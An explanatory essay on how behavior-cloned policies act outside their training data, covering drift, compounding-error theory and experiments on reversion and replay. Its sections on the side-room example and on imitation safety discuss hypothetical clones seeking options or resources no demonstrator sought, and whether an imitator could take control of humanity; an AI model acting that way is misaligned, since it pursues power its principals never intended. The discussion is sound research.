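# How behavior-cloned policies act in states their demonstrators never visited

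## Behavior cloning and three accounts of what it does outside its data

Behavior cloning trains a machine to act by copying recorded examples of someone else acting. Engineers have used it for road vehicles, robot arms and game-playing programs, and language models are trained in a very similar way when they learn to predict the next word a person wrote. Behavior cloning is attractive because nobody has to write down the goal of the task. A computer records a person doing the task, and the machine learns from the recording through the same kind of training that teaches a network to label photographs. The weakness appears when the machine acts alone, because it eventually reaches a situation that the recording does not contain and must still act. Researchers do not agree on how to describe what it does there.

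### The terms and the training objective

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as a camera image or the positions of a robot and nearby obstacles. An action is what the machine does at that moment, such as setting a steering angle, sending a motor command, or taking a step in one of four directions. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state or, more generally, a probability for each possible action. The probability of action a in state s is usually written π(a|s). In a run, the policy chooses an action and the world moves to a new state, and this repeats for H steps, where H is the horizon.

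The demonstrator is the source of the recorded actions. Much of the literature calls it an "expert", which can overstate its skill. Santana (2025) notes in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that the demonstrator may be a person at a keyboard, a hand-written controller or another trained policy, and that human demonstrators overshoot turns and hesitate. Behavior cloning trains a policy, here called a clone, on the recorded state-action pairs to predict the action from the state.

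With M recorded pairs, and θ standing for the network's adjustable weights, training looks for the θ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} -\ln \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j)$$

Each term penalizes the policy for giving the recorded action a low probability. The penalty is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, about 0.7 if it is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. The logarithm comes from maximum likelihood, which looks for the policy that would make the whole recording most probable. The probability of the recording is a product of many probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum that a computer can handle. For continuous actions such as steering angles, a common substitute is the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions. Each pair adds its own term, so the order of the pairs in the original drive does not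 affect the sum.

### What the objective leaves open

The sum runs only over recorded states, so two policies that agree on all of them get the same score, however much they differ at a state s′ that was not recorded.

Training still affects the policy's output at s′, but only as a side effect. The same weights produce the outputs for every state, so adjusting them to fit the recorded states also changes the outputs everywhere else. How those outputs change depends on the network's design, its initial weights, the optimizer, and any extra penalties the designer adds. The tendencies these factors create are called inductive bias.

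*Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (Christie, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) changes the policy's inductive bias without changing the data. In its running example, a robot has learned to close a coffee machine with a banana lying nearby. A state vector normally has more dimensions than an action, so at every state some small changes have no effect on the policy's action, at least to first order. The policy should ignore the banana and respond to the machine, but a limited set of demonstrations may not teach it to do so. The paper adds a training penalty that pushes the policy to ignore the same changes at neighboring states. On a real robot arm doing three manipulation tasks, this raised average success from 18% to 57% with no new demonstrations. The choice of bias made this difference even though the tests departed only modestly from the recordings, far less than an unfamiliar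 building would.

A second case bears on the idea that a clone acts at random in unfamiliar states. Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *XQCfD*, wanted that behavior because they planned to improve a clone by trial and error, and a clone that tries everything in unfamiliar states is a good starting point for exploration. An ordinary network would not reliably provide it; they describe its output away from the data as "undefined". They therefore built a different final layer, using random periodic functions, whose output approaches a fixed, maximally spread-out distribution as the state moves away from the recordings. An ordinary network may instead be quite confident in an arbitrary action.

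### ALVINN and the missing mistakes

This matters because a clone does not stay in the states it was trained on, since its own actions help determine which state comes next. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which produces a view of the object that no demonstration contained. The next action has to start from there. The difference between the states a policy was trained on and the states it meets when it acts is called covariate shift. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists it among the primary obstacles to deploying cloned policies that people can trust. Drift is a clone's movement into such off-distribution states through its own errors.

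The problem is about as old as the method. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) credits the method to Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University, who in the late 1980s built a small neural network called ALVINN to steer a converted Chevrolet van. *ALVINN*, Pomerleau's paper, describes the first version, which learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads and then drove the van along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second. Pomerleau hoped to replace the artificial pictures with real ones taken while a person drove, but he foresaw that the network would also need examples of how to get back to the road center after a mistake.

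Good drivers do not supply such examples, because they keep the van in the middle of the road. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau generated the examples with software that shifted each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of a quarter of a meter. This made 14 extra images in which the van appeared to be off center. For each one, Pomerleau adjusted the driver's steering direction to allow for the displacement. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving, the network could steer at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

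Pomerleau put the instruction to return to the center into the training labels, which reached only 1.75 meters to either side, so steering back within that range doesn't show that the network learned a goal of staying in the middle of the road. Whether it would have steered back from three meters out is again a question about behavior outside the training data.

Pomerleau warned that a long straight stretch during training would make the network "forget" curves and learn to steer straight ahead whatever the camera showed, so the training program kept a varied buffer of 200 road scenes to prevent this. The first version also handled forks badly. It could output two very different directions at once, one per branch, and the steering command would often swing between them. The network seems to have responded to road-like shapes without any representation of its destination. Pomerleau planned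 to add a map to address this.

### The side room

A small invented case separates the possible answers. A robot can move north, south, east or west. Its demonstrators have only ever driven it east, along a corridor, to a charging dock. One day it slips on the way and ends up in a side room that appears in none of the recordings. The room has these surroundings:

- South leads back to the corridor, and so to the dock.
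- East is a blank wall.
- North leads to a hall with six further rooms.
- West is a stairwell that the robot cannot leave once it is in.

On the first account, nothing the clone has learned applies here, and its behavior is noise or a default output. If it is noise, the clone picks a direction at random, and the robot ends up in the stairwell about one time in four. With an ordinary network, the randomness may come from the initial weights instead, so that one trained network always goes west from this spot and another, trained on the same recordings, always goes north. A default output is what a network produces when its input provides little useful information, such as the average of the recorded actions or the most common one. Here every recorded action is "east", so the robot pushes against the wall. Pomerleau's worry about straight roads is similar.

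On the second account, the clone learned what the demonstrators' actions were for by copying them. The recordings all end at the dock, so the rule it learned may be closer to "get to the dock" than to "go east". A clone with that rule pursues an extrapolated goal, meaning the demonstrators' outcome in a state they never visited, and it goes south. Most people would hope for this from a copy, and a human driver would do the same. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025), a study of robot manipulation and video games, asks the underlying question of how to extract what the expert would do in observations that the data do not cover.

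The third account predicts that the policy will go north, because a hall with six rooms offers more places to go than a corridor with a dock at the end. Going north is an option-preserving action, meaning that it keeps many later outcomes reachable, whatever the final aim turns out to be. The account's reasoning is that many different goals favor the same intermediate steps, so a system whose goals were left unsettled by training might tend toward those steps anyway. Nobody demonstrated going north, and it does not serve the demonstrators' purpose.

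These three policies all have a training loss of zero, so we can't use the recordings to distinguish them. The first always outputs "east", whatever its camera shows. The second heads for the dock from anywhere in the building. The third drives east in the corridor and looks for open space everywhere else.

The example favors the default. Training lowered the probability of "south" and "north" in every state it covered, because neither was ever the recorded action. To go south, the clone would need some internal representation of where the dock is, and a link from that representation to an action it has never seen anyone take. The second account would be much more likely to hold if the demonstrators had driven to many docks from many directions. The side room illustrates how the accounts disagree, but evidence for choosing between them has to come from clones with richer training.

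One visit to the room wouldn't settle much either. A robot that moves at random goes south a quarter of the time, and when it does, it looks purposeful. If it chose afresh on each visit, the chance of ten visits all ending in the hall would be about one in a million. But a network that always gives the same output for the same input would make the same move all ten times, even if that move were arbitrary. A serious test therefore has to vary the room or retrain the network and see whether the pattern persists.

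### Why the direction matters

People sometimes propose imitation as a way to build powerful machines that do not seek power. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) gives the most direct defense of this idea. Cohen and Hutter observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had such control. A machine that took over and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell from one. Since an advanced imitation learner "will likely imitate humans well", it would very likely not do this. By contrast, they consider reinforcement learning agents and other long-term planners dangerous. Designers train these systems to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible.

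The argument depends mostly on the premise that the clone imitates well, and that premise concerns unfamiliar states. No training set records what a person does on finding an unguarded way to take control of everything. If clones go south in the side-room example, the copy behaves in the new situation roughly as the person would have, and the argument holds for demonstrators one would trust in that situation. If they push against the wall, the copy makes errors with no consistent direction, and accidents are the main concern. If they go north, they are gathering options that no demonstrator sought, which would be a real difficulty for the proposal.

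*Imitation Learning Considered Unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) describes a failure that could arise when a clone learns to plan. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible network that learns to predict them should end up with something like a planning process inside it, though probably not exactly the right one. For example, the person might plan only so far ahead, or want only so much of something, while the network's version lacks that limit. Such a clone would match the person in ordinary situations but, unlike the person, would have reasons to acquire resources. Krueger presents this as a possibility and is uncertain how much it matters.

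Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to model its whole dataset. They argue that a model on which people act like people in most contexts, but like perfect optimizers in a few special ones, would be an unnecessarily complicated explanation of the data, and a good learner should prefer the simpler one. They restrict the claim to sufficiently advanced learners, so a small robot stuck against a wall is no counterexample. The reply has some force against the worry that the network mistakes human planning for optimal planning. It has less against the worry that the network leaves out a limit the recordings never tested, because dropping a limit can make a model simpler while still fitting the data. Experiments on clones can begin to show how training generalizes in such cases, including which simplification a network makes when the data permit several.

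## How small imitation errors grow into drift

How far a clone moves into unfamiliar states depends on how its small errors accumulate during a run. Theorists have proved results that seem to conflict. In some, the clone's losses don't depend on the length of the run, and in others they grow exponentially with it. Different assumptions about the data, the kind of actions and the physical system explain most of the conflict.

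### When one mistake costs the rest of the run

Suppose that in states like the recorded ones, a clone picks a different action from the demonstrator's with probability ε at each step. One mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar, and in the worst case it gets nothing right from then on. The stairwell in the side-room example works this way, since the robot cannot leave it. The chance of at least one mistake by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)^t. Adding this up over the run gives the expected number of lost steps, counting the mistake itself:

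$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right] \approx \frac{\varepsilon H^2}{2} \quad \text{when } \varepsilon H \text{ is small}$$

The loss grows roughly with the square of the run's length because a longer run gives the clone more chances to make a first mistake and leaves more steps to lose after it. With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the clone loses about 4.9 steps on average. It would lose only 0.1 if each mistake affected only the step where it happened. Doubling the run to 200 steps raises the average loss to about 18.8, almost four times as much. About 90% of the 100-step runs contain no mistake, so all of the loss comes from the other runs, which lose roughly half their steps on average.

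Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that, in general, if each step costs between 0 and 1, a clone's total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most εH², where ε is now the clone's average error rate on the demonstrator's states. This bound is twice the figure above because it holds wherever in the run the errors fall. For example, a clone with an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could have a 10% error rate at the first step and none afterwards. It would lose all 100 steps in one run out of ten, or 10 steps on average, which is exactly εH².

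The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point to an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time, using its own previous output as input. Kääriäinen's formula applies when each item has two possible values and one mistake makes every later output wrong until a second mistake happens to correct it. For the same ε and H, the formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes. Over a very long run, the program is wrong half the time, the same rate as random guessing.

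In many real tasks, mistakes can be corrected. For example, a driver who drifts toward the shoulder can usually steer back. DAgger adds expert labels for the states the learner itself reaches, and Ross and colleagues prove an error bound for it that grows only linearly in H when the expert can recover quickly.

### When longer runs do no extra harm

The εH² bound treats ε as fixed. In practice ε depends on the amount of data, and longer demonstrations provide more data. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in 2024 that this extra data can remove much or all of the dependence on horizon. Their analysis uses logarithmic loss, the training objective from the previous section, which fits entire runs even though it is computed one step at a time.

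A simplified case gives the idea. Suppose the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, and training chooses among N candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's own. Take a candidate that departs from the demonstrator at some point in a fraction p of runs. Its chance of agreeing with n recorded runs at every step is (1 − p)^n, which soon becomes tiny. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that still fits all the recordings satisfies

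$$p \le \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million candidates, 1,000 recorded runs and δ = 0.01, the surviving candidates depart from the demonstrator in fewer than 1.9% of runs. The calculation does not involve H. The bound also holds when the clone acts alone, because the clone visits the same states as the demonstrator until its first departure.

If the total reward in a run is at most R, the clone loses at most pR on average. This limit doesn't depend on the run's length H when the task gives a single reward for success, but it grows linearly with H when the task gives a reward at every step, because R is then proportional to H.

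This linear growth is consistent with the quadratic bound, εH². If a clone departs in a fraction p of runs, its average error per step can be as low as about p/H, no matter when it departs. Substituting ε = p/H into the bound gives pH, which also grows linearly with H.

The argument holds only if the policy uses the same parameters at every time step. If each of the H steps had its own network, chosen from N candidates, there would be N^H possible combinations. The logarithm of that number has an extra factor of H, so the quadratic growth returns in tasks that give a reward at each step. The candidates must also include the demonstrator's policy. Otherwise some error rate remains however many runs the designer records, and each additional step adds another chance of a harmful error.

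Foster, Block and Misra tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and on the Atari game Beamrider. In Walker2d, the clone's shortfall against the demonstrator did not depend on the horizon. In Beamrider, it shrank slightly as the horizon grew. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) instead reports a strong dependence on horizon for behavior cloning in similar tasks. In those tasks, the learner can't see everything the expert sees, so it can't represent the expert's policy exactly. The paper suggests that this mismatch, called misspecification, may be a more basic cause of compounding errors than a shortage of data. That seems plausible, especially for robots that copy people, because people act on memory and on things outside the camera's view.

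### Continuous actions

A clone that chooses among four directions can match its demonstrator exactly, but one that outputs a steering angle almost never does. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with a learner that must estimate a function on an interval from n exact samples. The typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the estimate still differs from the true function at practically every new point. Counting how often the clone departs from its demonstrator is therefore useless when actions are continuous, because it departs at the first step. The outcome depends on how the physical system responds to a small deviation.

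One might expect a stable system to absorb it. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong definition of stability, which compares two runs of the same system. The runs start in states x₁ and x₁′ and receive commands u and u′:

$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^t\|x_1-x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|, \qquad \rho<1$$

The effects of the initial difference and of every past difference in commands fade over time. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a displacement of 10 centimeters falls to at most 3.5 centimeters after ten steps. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that cloning can fail badly even if the system has this property both when nobody is controlling it and when the demonstrator is.

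Their proof depends on two systems that are indistinguishable in the recordings. The version below uses one of the parameter values they allow. Its state has two coordinates, x and y, and at each step the policy adds a push u to x and a push v to y.

| | Next x | Next y | Demonstrator's u |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.5x + 0.75y + u | −0.75x + v | −1.5x − 0.75y |
| System B | −0.875x + 0.75y + u | v | 0.875x − 0.75y |

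Both systems return to zero if nothing disturbs them. In system A, x grows at first, but this drives y in the opposite direction, and y then pulls x back.

Every recording of these two systems has x = 0, where the demonstrator's push on x is −0.75y and both systems move in the same way. A clone that copies this push will apply −0.75y plus some multiple a of x, and the recordings don't determine a. Once x differs from zero, each step multiplies it by 1.5 + a in system A and by a − 0.875 in system B. The deviation shrinks in A only if a is between −2.5 and −0.5, and in B only if a is between −0.125 and 1.875, so no value works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, enlarges the deviation by about 19% per step in either system, or 31-fold over 20 steps.

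This happens because the clone's push of −0.75y cancels the influence of y on x that kept system A stable. The demonstrator cancels it too, but also applies the right correction for x, which the clone was never shown. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, although it would copy the demonstrator poorly in the recorded states.

To make x nonzero, the full construction starts half the runs in a separate region, where the demonstrator's action is a complicated function of the state. The clone can learn that function only approximately, and its error there becomes a small value of x. If ε_n is the error the clone can achieve on the demonstrator's states after n demonstrations, its worst-case error when acting alone for H steps is at least a constant times 1.05^H ε_n, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

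The theorem covers clones whose actions depend smoothly on the current state alone, and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. Within that class, every training method that learns only from the demonstrations fails, even one that knows the task's reward. Knowing the dynamics would help, because the designer could then reject every policy that makes the system unstable. A harsher result holds if the system may be unstable when left alone. For some such systems with enough dimensions, the error of any learner that has only the demonstrations grows like 2^H up to a ceiling.

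The theorem describes the worst case, which ordinary robots may not resemble. In Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, the clones showed no dependence on horizon.

### A clone can do worse than noise

Simchowitz and colleagues built a version of their difficult system and trained several kinds of cloned policy on it. The demonstrator keeps one coordinate at exactly zero, so they measured how far that coordinate moved from zero under each policy. For comparison, they also ran a policy that issued random commands and one that issued none.

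The random and zero commands caused larger errors at first, but the stable system damped them, and over longer runs both did better than every learned policy. Ordinary behavior cloning did particularly badly. With more training, its error on held-out demonstrations fell, but its deviation when acting alone rose.

Random commands don't depend on the current deviation, so they increase it about as often as they reduce it. A clone responds to the deviation, so if it has learned the wrong response, it makes the same kind of error at every step, and each error enlarges the deviation that triggers the next. Drift can therefore be systematic, and calling an off-distribution clone "noisy" can understate the harm. Outputting zero by default would have been safer here than the learned response.

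The comparison provides little evidence of how often this happens, since the system was designed to be difficult. In most tasks, a robot that does nothing makes no progress. But the experiment does show that a clone can behave worse than a policy that acts at random.

### Ways around the exponential growth

A policy outside the class that the theorem covers may avoid this growth in error. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional system that multiplies its state x by either ρ or −ρ at each step, where ρ is greater than 1 and the sign is fixed but unknown. The policy can alternate between pushes of −ρx and ρx. Whichever sign is right, one of the first two pushes cancels the state exactly, and it stays at zero. The policy can also choose between the two pushes by a coin flip. Each flip has an even chance of cancelling the state, so a deviation survives t steps with probability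 2^−t, though it grows for as long as it survives.

The coin-flipping policy's randomness depends on the state, which the theorem excludes. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by refining random numbers in steps, can also have state-dependent randomness, and they did better than ordinary cloning on the difficult system. Engineers usually prefer them because they can represent several ways of doing a task, but here they helped even though the demonstrator had only one way. The experiment does not establish that they helped for the same reason as the coin flip.

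Action chunking, in which a policy predicts several actions from one observation and carries out some or all of them before observing again, did better still. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain the benefit through stability. A stable system shrinks the clone's deviation while the clone isn't reacting to it. As a rough illustration, suppose one badly learned reaction enlarges a deviation fivefold, and the system alone then removes 10% of what remains at each step. After sixteen steps without a new reaction, the deviation is smaller than it was before the bad one. Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks, total error is at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrator's states, whatever the horizon. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm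 of the system's stability constants.

This guarantee requires the clone to execute the chunk, rather than predict many actions and use only the first. The system must also be stable without the policy's feedback. Robot arms often achieve this through a fast low-level controller that holds the arm at the commanded position. For systems without that stability, Zhang and colleagues add random disturbances to the demonstrator's movements in some recordings, but store the action the demonstrator intended. The training data then include responses to small deviations in the directions where errors would grow, much as Pomerleau's shifted images supplied views of a van off center.

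Simchowitz and colleagues proved a related theorem for demonstrations that already spread widely around the usual path. If the demonstrator's control is also stable, the error of plain behavior cloning grows at most linearly with H, apart from a small term for the edges of the data.

### What later work adds

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested the common idea that chunking helps because the policy makes fewer decisions. They trained policies to predict 20 actions at a time on 90 simulated manipulation tasks, each with 50 human demonstrations. They then ran the same policies with a delay, choosing a new action at every step from an observation several steps old. The delayed policies matched or beat chunked execution on average, even though they made more decisions.

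Part of the explanation is that the demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from the observation ten steps earlier, which suggests that people do not act on the current view alone. A clone restricted to that view cannot represent their behavior, so the misspecification problem applies. Lazzati and colleagues also find that using older observations reduces compounding error. This fits the stability explanation, because a delayed policy cannot react immediately to its latest mistake. Delay alone was not enough in every setting, but choosing the delay at random matched chunking in all of them, apparently because the different delays act like a group of models whose errors partly cancel.

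*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) directly tests the theory's premise. It tracks how an action error grows or shrinks from individual states, both when the policy completes its chunk and when it replans. Clearly stable states were uncommon, and amplification was common among states with a conclusive measurement. The amplification rate also depended on how long the error was tracked, because deviations often grew quickly and then leveled off. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee may therefore not apply in many of the states a robot passes through, even where chunking improves its overall success.

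The motor controller also affects drift. Many robots pass the policy's commanded position to a controller with two settings, stiffness and damping. Stiffness sets how hard the controller pulls toward the target, and damping sets how strongly it resists motion. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, shows that these settings affect how large a position error results from a given action error. The paper's guarantee is tightest for soft, heavily damped control and loosest for stiff, lightly damped control. Someone who compares clones by prediction error alone can therefore choose the wrong controller.

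Some robot models divide each continuous action into bins, so that they can predict actions the way a language model predicts words. This makes exact matches possible again, as in the discrete case, but rounding introduces an error that Simchowitz and colleagues warn can compound exponentially. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) proves that the effect of this error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the dynamics are stable and the policy meets a smoothness condition. Only some ways of choosing the bins satisfy that condition.

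The main results differ in their assumptions as follows:

| Setting | Growth of the clone's loss with H | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed error rate ε, no recovery after a mistake | Up to εH² | Ross and Bagnell |
| Log loss, shared parameters, demonstrator's policy among the candidates | None if total reward is capped, linear if each step pays | Foster, Block and Misra |
| Continuous actions, stable system, smooth clone acting on the current state | Exponential in the worst case | Simchowitz and colleagues |
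| Continuous actions, stable system, long executed chunks | None | Zhang and colleagues |
| Continuous actions, possibly unstable system, demonstrations only | Exponential in the worst case for any learner | Simchowitz and colleagues |
| Continuous actions, stable control by the demonstrator, widely spread data | At most about linear | Simchowitz and colleagues |

All of these bounds measure how bad drift gets, not what the drifting clone is aiming at, if anything. In Ross and Bagnell's worst case, each step after the mistake gets the same penalty whether the robot pushes against a wall or explores the hall. In the continuous case, a common measure is distance from the demonstrator's path, so a robot that found a new route to the dock would count as in error along the way. A single wrong coefficient can also make a clone's deviation grow steadily in one direction, so a consistent direction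 is weak evidence of a goal.

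## The view that a drifting clone acts on noise and defaults

A network turns any input into some output, so a clone in an unfamiliar state always does something. On the most deflationary account, the clone's actions in the side room no longer have anything to do with the dock and come from constants inside the network, recorded movements that the network reproduces, or chance.

This view has the advantage of not assuming that the clone has a goal. The training loss measures how closely the clone matches each recorded action but not what the action achieved, so a goal could arise only as a by-product. An experiment that moves or removes whatever the demonstrator was after could prove the view wrong. If the clone has no goal, its behavior should stay much the same.

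### Random, average and replayed action

Suppose the corridor has a bend, so that 70% of the recorded actions are "east" and 30% are "south". The robot slips into the side room, where a wall still blocks the way east and the way back is south. If it acts at random, it is as likely to enter the stairwell as to leave by the exit.

If a drifting clone produces the average action, it gives "east" a probability of 70% and "south" 30%, whatever its camera shows. A robot that always takes the more likely action then pushes east against the wall forever. One that samples its action from these probabilities has a 30% chance of going south at each step, so it gets back to the corridor within ten steps 97% of the time. If the clone instead predicts a continuous heading and is trained with squared error, the average points about 23 degrees south of east, a direction nobody drove in the demonstrations.

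If the robot replays a stretch of one recording, say eight moves east followed by four south, it hits the wall eight times and then leaves through the exit.

The averaging robot and the replaying robot were not looking for the dock, though an observer could easily conclude that they were. Swapping the exit and the hall would show this, because both robots would then enter the hall and seem to prefer open space.

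Pure randomness has the least support of these versions. Palenicek and colleagues had to build a special final layer to produce random actions, and the clones in the experiments below mostly behaved in a more orderly way.

### Reversion to a constant

Many researchers have assumed that networks behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs, giving wrong answers with high confidence. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more regular pattern in networks with high-dimensional inputs such as images. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions tended to move toward a single constant. This constant was often close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the best prediction for a network that must give every input the same answer:

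$$f^* = \arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here y_i is the correct answer for training example i, N is the number of examples, and 𝓛 is the loss. For squared error, f* is the mean of the training answers. For cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss that behavior cloning uses with discrete actions, f* is the frequency of each answer in the training set, which gives the 70% and 30% in the bent corridor example.

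The proposed mechanism is that unfamiliar inputs shrink as they pass through the network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. After training, the matrices respond strongly only to the few directions that training inputs occupy. An unfamiliar input lies more in other directions, so the multiplication shrinks it further at each layer. By the last layers, the biases largely determine the output.

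In an invented example, the biases alone favor "east" by 0.85 on the network's logarithmic score scale, which corresponds to the 70% above. At a recorded bend, the camera image adds 6 in favor of "south", and the probability of "east" falls to 0.6%. If an unfamiliar image adds only one-twentieth as much, or 0.3, the probability of "east" is 63%, close to the 70% from the biases alone.

Kang and colleagues checked these steps on networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the signal in the later layers shrank, and less of it lay in the directions to which the weights respond. When they set the signal at a late layer to zero, the output closely matched the optimal constant solution. To help explain why the biases encode this solution, they proved that in a simplified network the final bias is proportional to the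 sum of the labels of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. Assuming those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, the bias approximates the optimal constant solution.

The wider test covered eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. The unfamiliar inputs included sketches in place of photographs, blurred faces, and skin lesions from patients in other countries. Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each set was by training a small classifier to tell it from the training data. The more easily the classifier told them apart, the closer the main network's predictions were to the constant. This held fairly consistently for three losses and for both convolutional networks and transformers. Networks that predicted a mean and a spread gave larger spreads on unfamiliar inputs, so the outputs were not simply getting smaller.

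The constant can be a cautious answer or a reckless one, depending on what the designer trains the network to predict. In one task, which involved sorting pictures into ten classes, a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. A network trained to predict these rewards has a constant of −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more often as the pictures became less familiar. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because "abstain" was never the right answer in its training data. Likewise, if no demonstrator ever stopped and waited for help, a clone's constant gives no probability to stopping.

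Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. When they altered images to fool a digit classifier, the images produced stronger internal signals and the predictions moved away from the constant. Speckled noise had the same effect on a network that predicts people's ages from photographs. The predicted ages rose as the noise increased, possibly because the network had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles. A clone could respond similarly when an unfamiliar state contains a feature that strongly triggers a learned response.

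These were all prediction tasks, in which one answer has no effect on the next input, and the paper leaves imitation learning to future work. When a gripper is only slightly out of place, the policy's input image is still very similar to its training images, so the pull toward the constant should be weak at first. Reversion is more plausible for a clone that has already drifted far.

### When the output runs away instead

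Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, limit the result to networks whose outputs or internal signals are bounded. Probabilities, for example, cannot exceed 100%, and many image networks contain normalization layers that rescale the signals. A plain regression network with a few inputs and neither of these restraints tends to continue the trend at the edge of its training range. If it is trained on the curve x² between −3 and 3, it may continue past 3 with a slope of about 6 and predict roughly 27 at x = 6, where the right answer is 36 and the average training answer is 3. One network they trained returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the right answer is 40,000.

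A clone of this kind might steer harder the farther it gets from the center of the lane. This looks like a determined effort to return if the clone has learned the right direction, but if it has learned the wrong one, it does worse than noise. Rocha and colleagues regard this runaway trend and constant steering as versions of the same failure, since in neither case does the clone compute the rule behind the data. But they point out that a piecewise-linear network can correctly extend a piecewise-linear rule to any distance. So if the demonstrator's steering was proportional to the van's displacement, a clone could steer back correctly from far outside its data without representing any goal.

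The default may also depend on only part of the training data. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate (2024)* examines language models after finetuning, a later round of training on chosen responses. The models' invented answers to unfamiliar questions tended to resemble the responses attached to unfamiliar finetuning examples. Changing those responses to "I don't know" could change what a model answers when it doesn't know. If robot policies work similarly, a few odd recordings could strongly influence what the clone does elsewhere.

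### The cup-grasping experiments

The best evidence for replay comes from a diffusion policy that outputs a whole sequence of actions at a time. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained one on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup. The cup was in a different place each time, and the places were evenly spaced over the work area except for an empty square in the middle. The policy saw the scene through a fixed camera and a camera on the robot's wrist. Because there was only one demonstration per place, the policy never had to choose between two ways of reaching a cup in the same place.

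The experimenters then tried four kinds of change:

- They put the cup between training positions.
- They moved it slowly from one training position to another through the empty square.
- They moved it gradually out of the fixed camera's view.
- They left it at a training position but added distractions, such as a roll of tape, a hammer or different lighting. In the most extreme cases they replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog.

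If the policy had learned a general rule for reaching, a cup halfway between two training positions should have produced a movement halfway between two recordings. To check this, He and colleagues computed a similarity score:

$$S = 1 - \frac{d(\text{new sequence},\ \text{nearest recording})}{d(\text{nearest recording},\ \text{second-nearest recording})}$$

The distance d is an average over matched points along the two paths. If the two nearest recordings are 10 centimeters apart and the new movement stays within half a centimeter of one of them, the score is 0.95. A movement halfway between them scores 0.5, and a perfect replay scores 1.

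In every kind of test, the policy almost exactly reproduced one of the training sequences. When the cup was between training positions, it followed the sequence for one of the neighboring positions. When there were distractions, it mostly fell back on one or two sequences. Even in response to the cat and dog pictures, it produced a sequence that closely resembled one from training.

The pictures are a little less drastic a change than they sound, because they replaced only one of the two camera views. The cup was still where it had been in training, so the wrist camera may have supplied a familiar image. The score also doesn't measure whether a movement succeeds. In two of seven altered scenes, the policy reproduced a recording that was wrong for the cup's position.

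He and colleagues then built an explicit lookup table. A small network compresses the current camera images into a list of numbers, and the system finds the most similar stored list and plays the actions recorded with it. On the real robot, this table matched the diffusion policy's perfect success rate at the training positions, using less than 1% of the memory and computing time. The table contains no representation of a goal, so success at this task is no evidence that the diffusion policy has one. Their equal performance also doesn't show that the two systems work the same way inside.

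The experimenters warn that these results all come from a small dataset. They illustrate the problem with diffusion networks that learn to place points along the outline of a star. With 20 training points, a tiny network produced erratic results and a very large one reproduced the training points. With 100,000 points, the tiny network drew something like a hexagon and the large one drew the star. Most diffusion policies resemble the large network with 20 points, since they have over 100 million parameters and perhaps 50 to 200 demonstrations. With enough demonstrations they might begin to generalize, although He and colleagues think this is beyond current practice.

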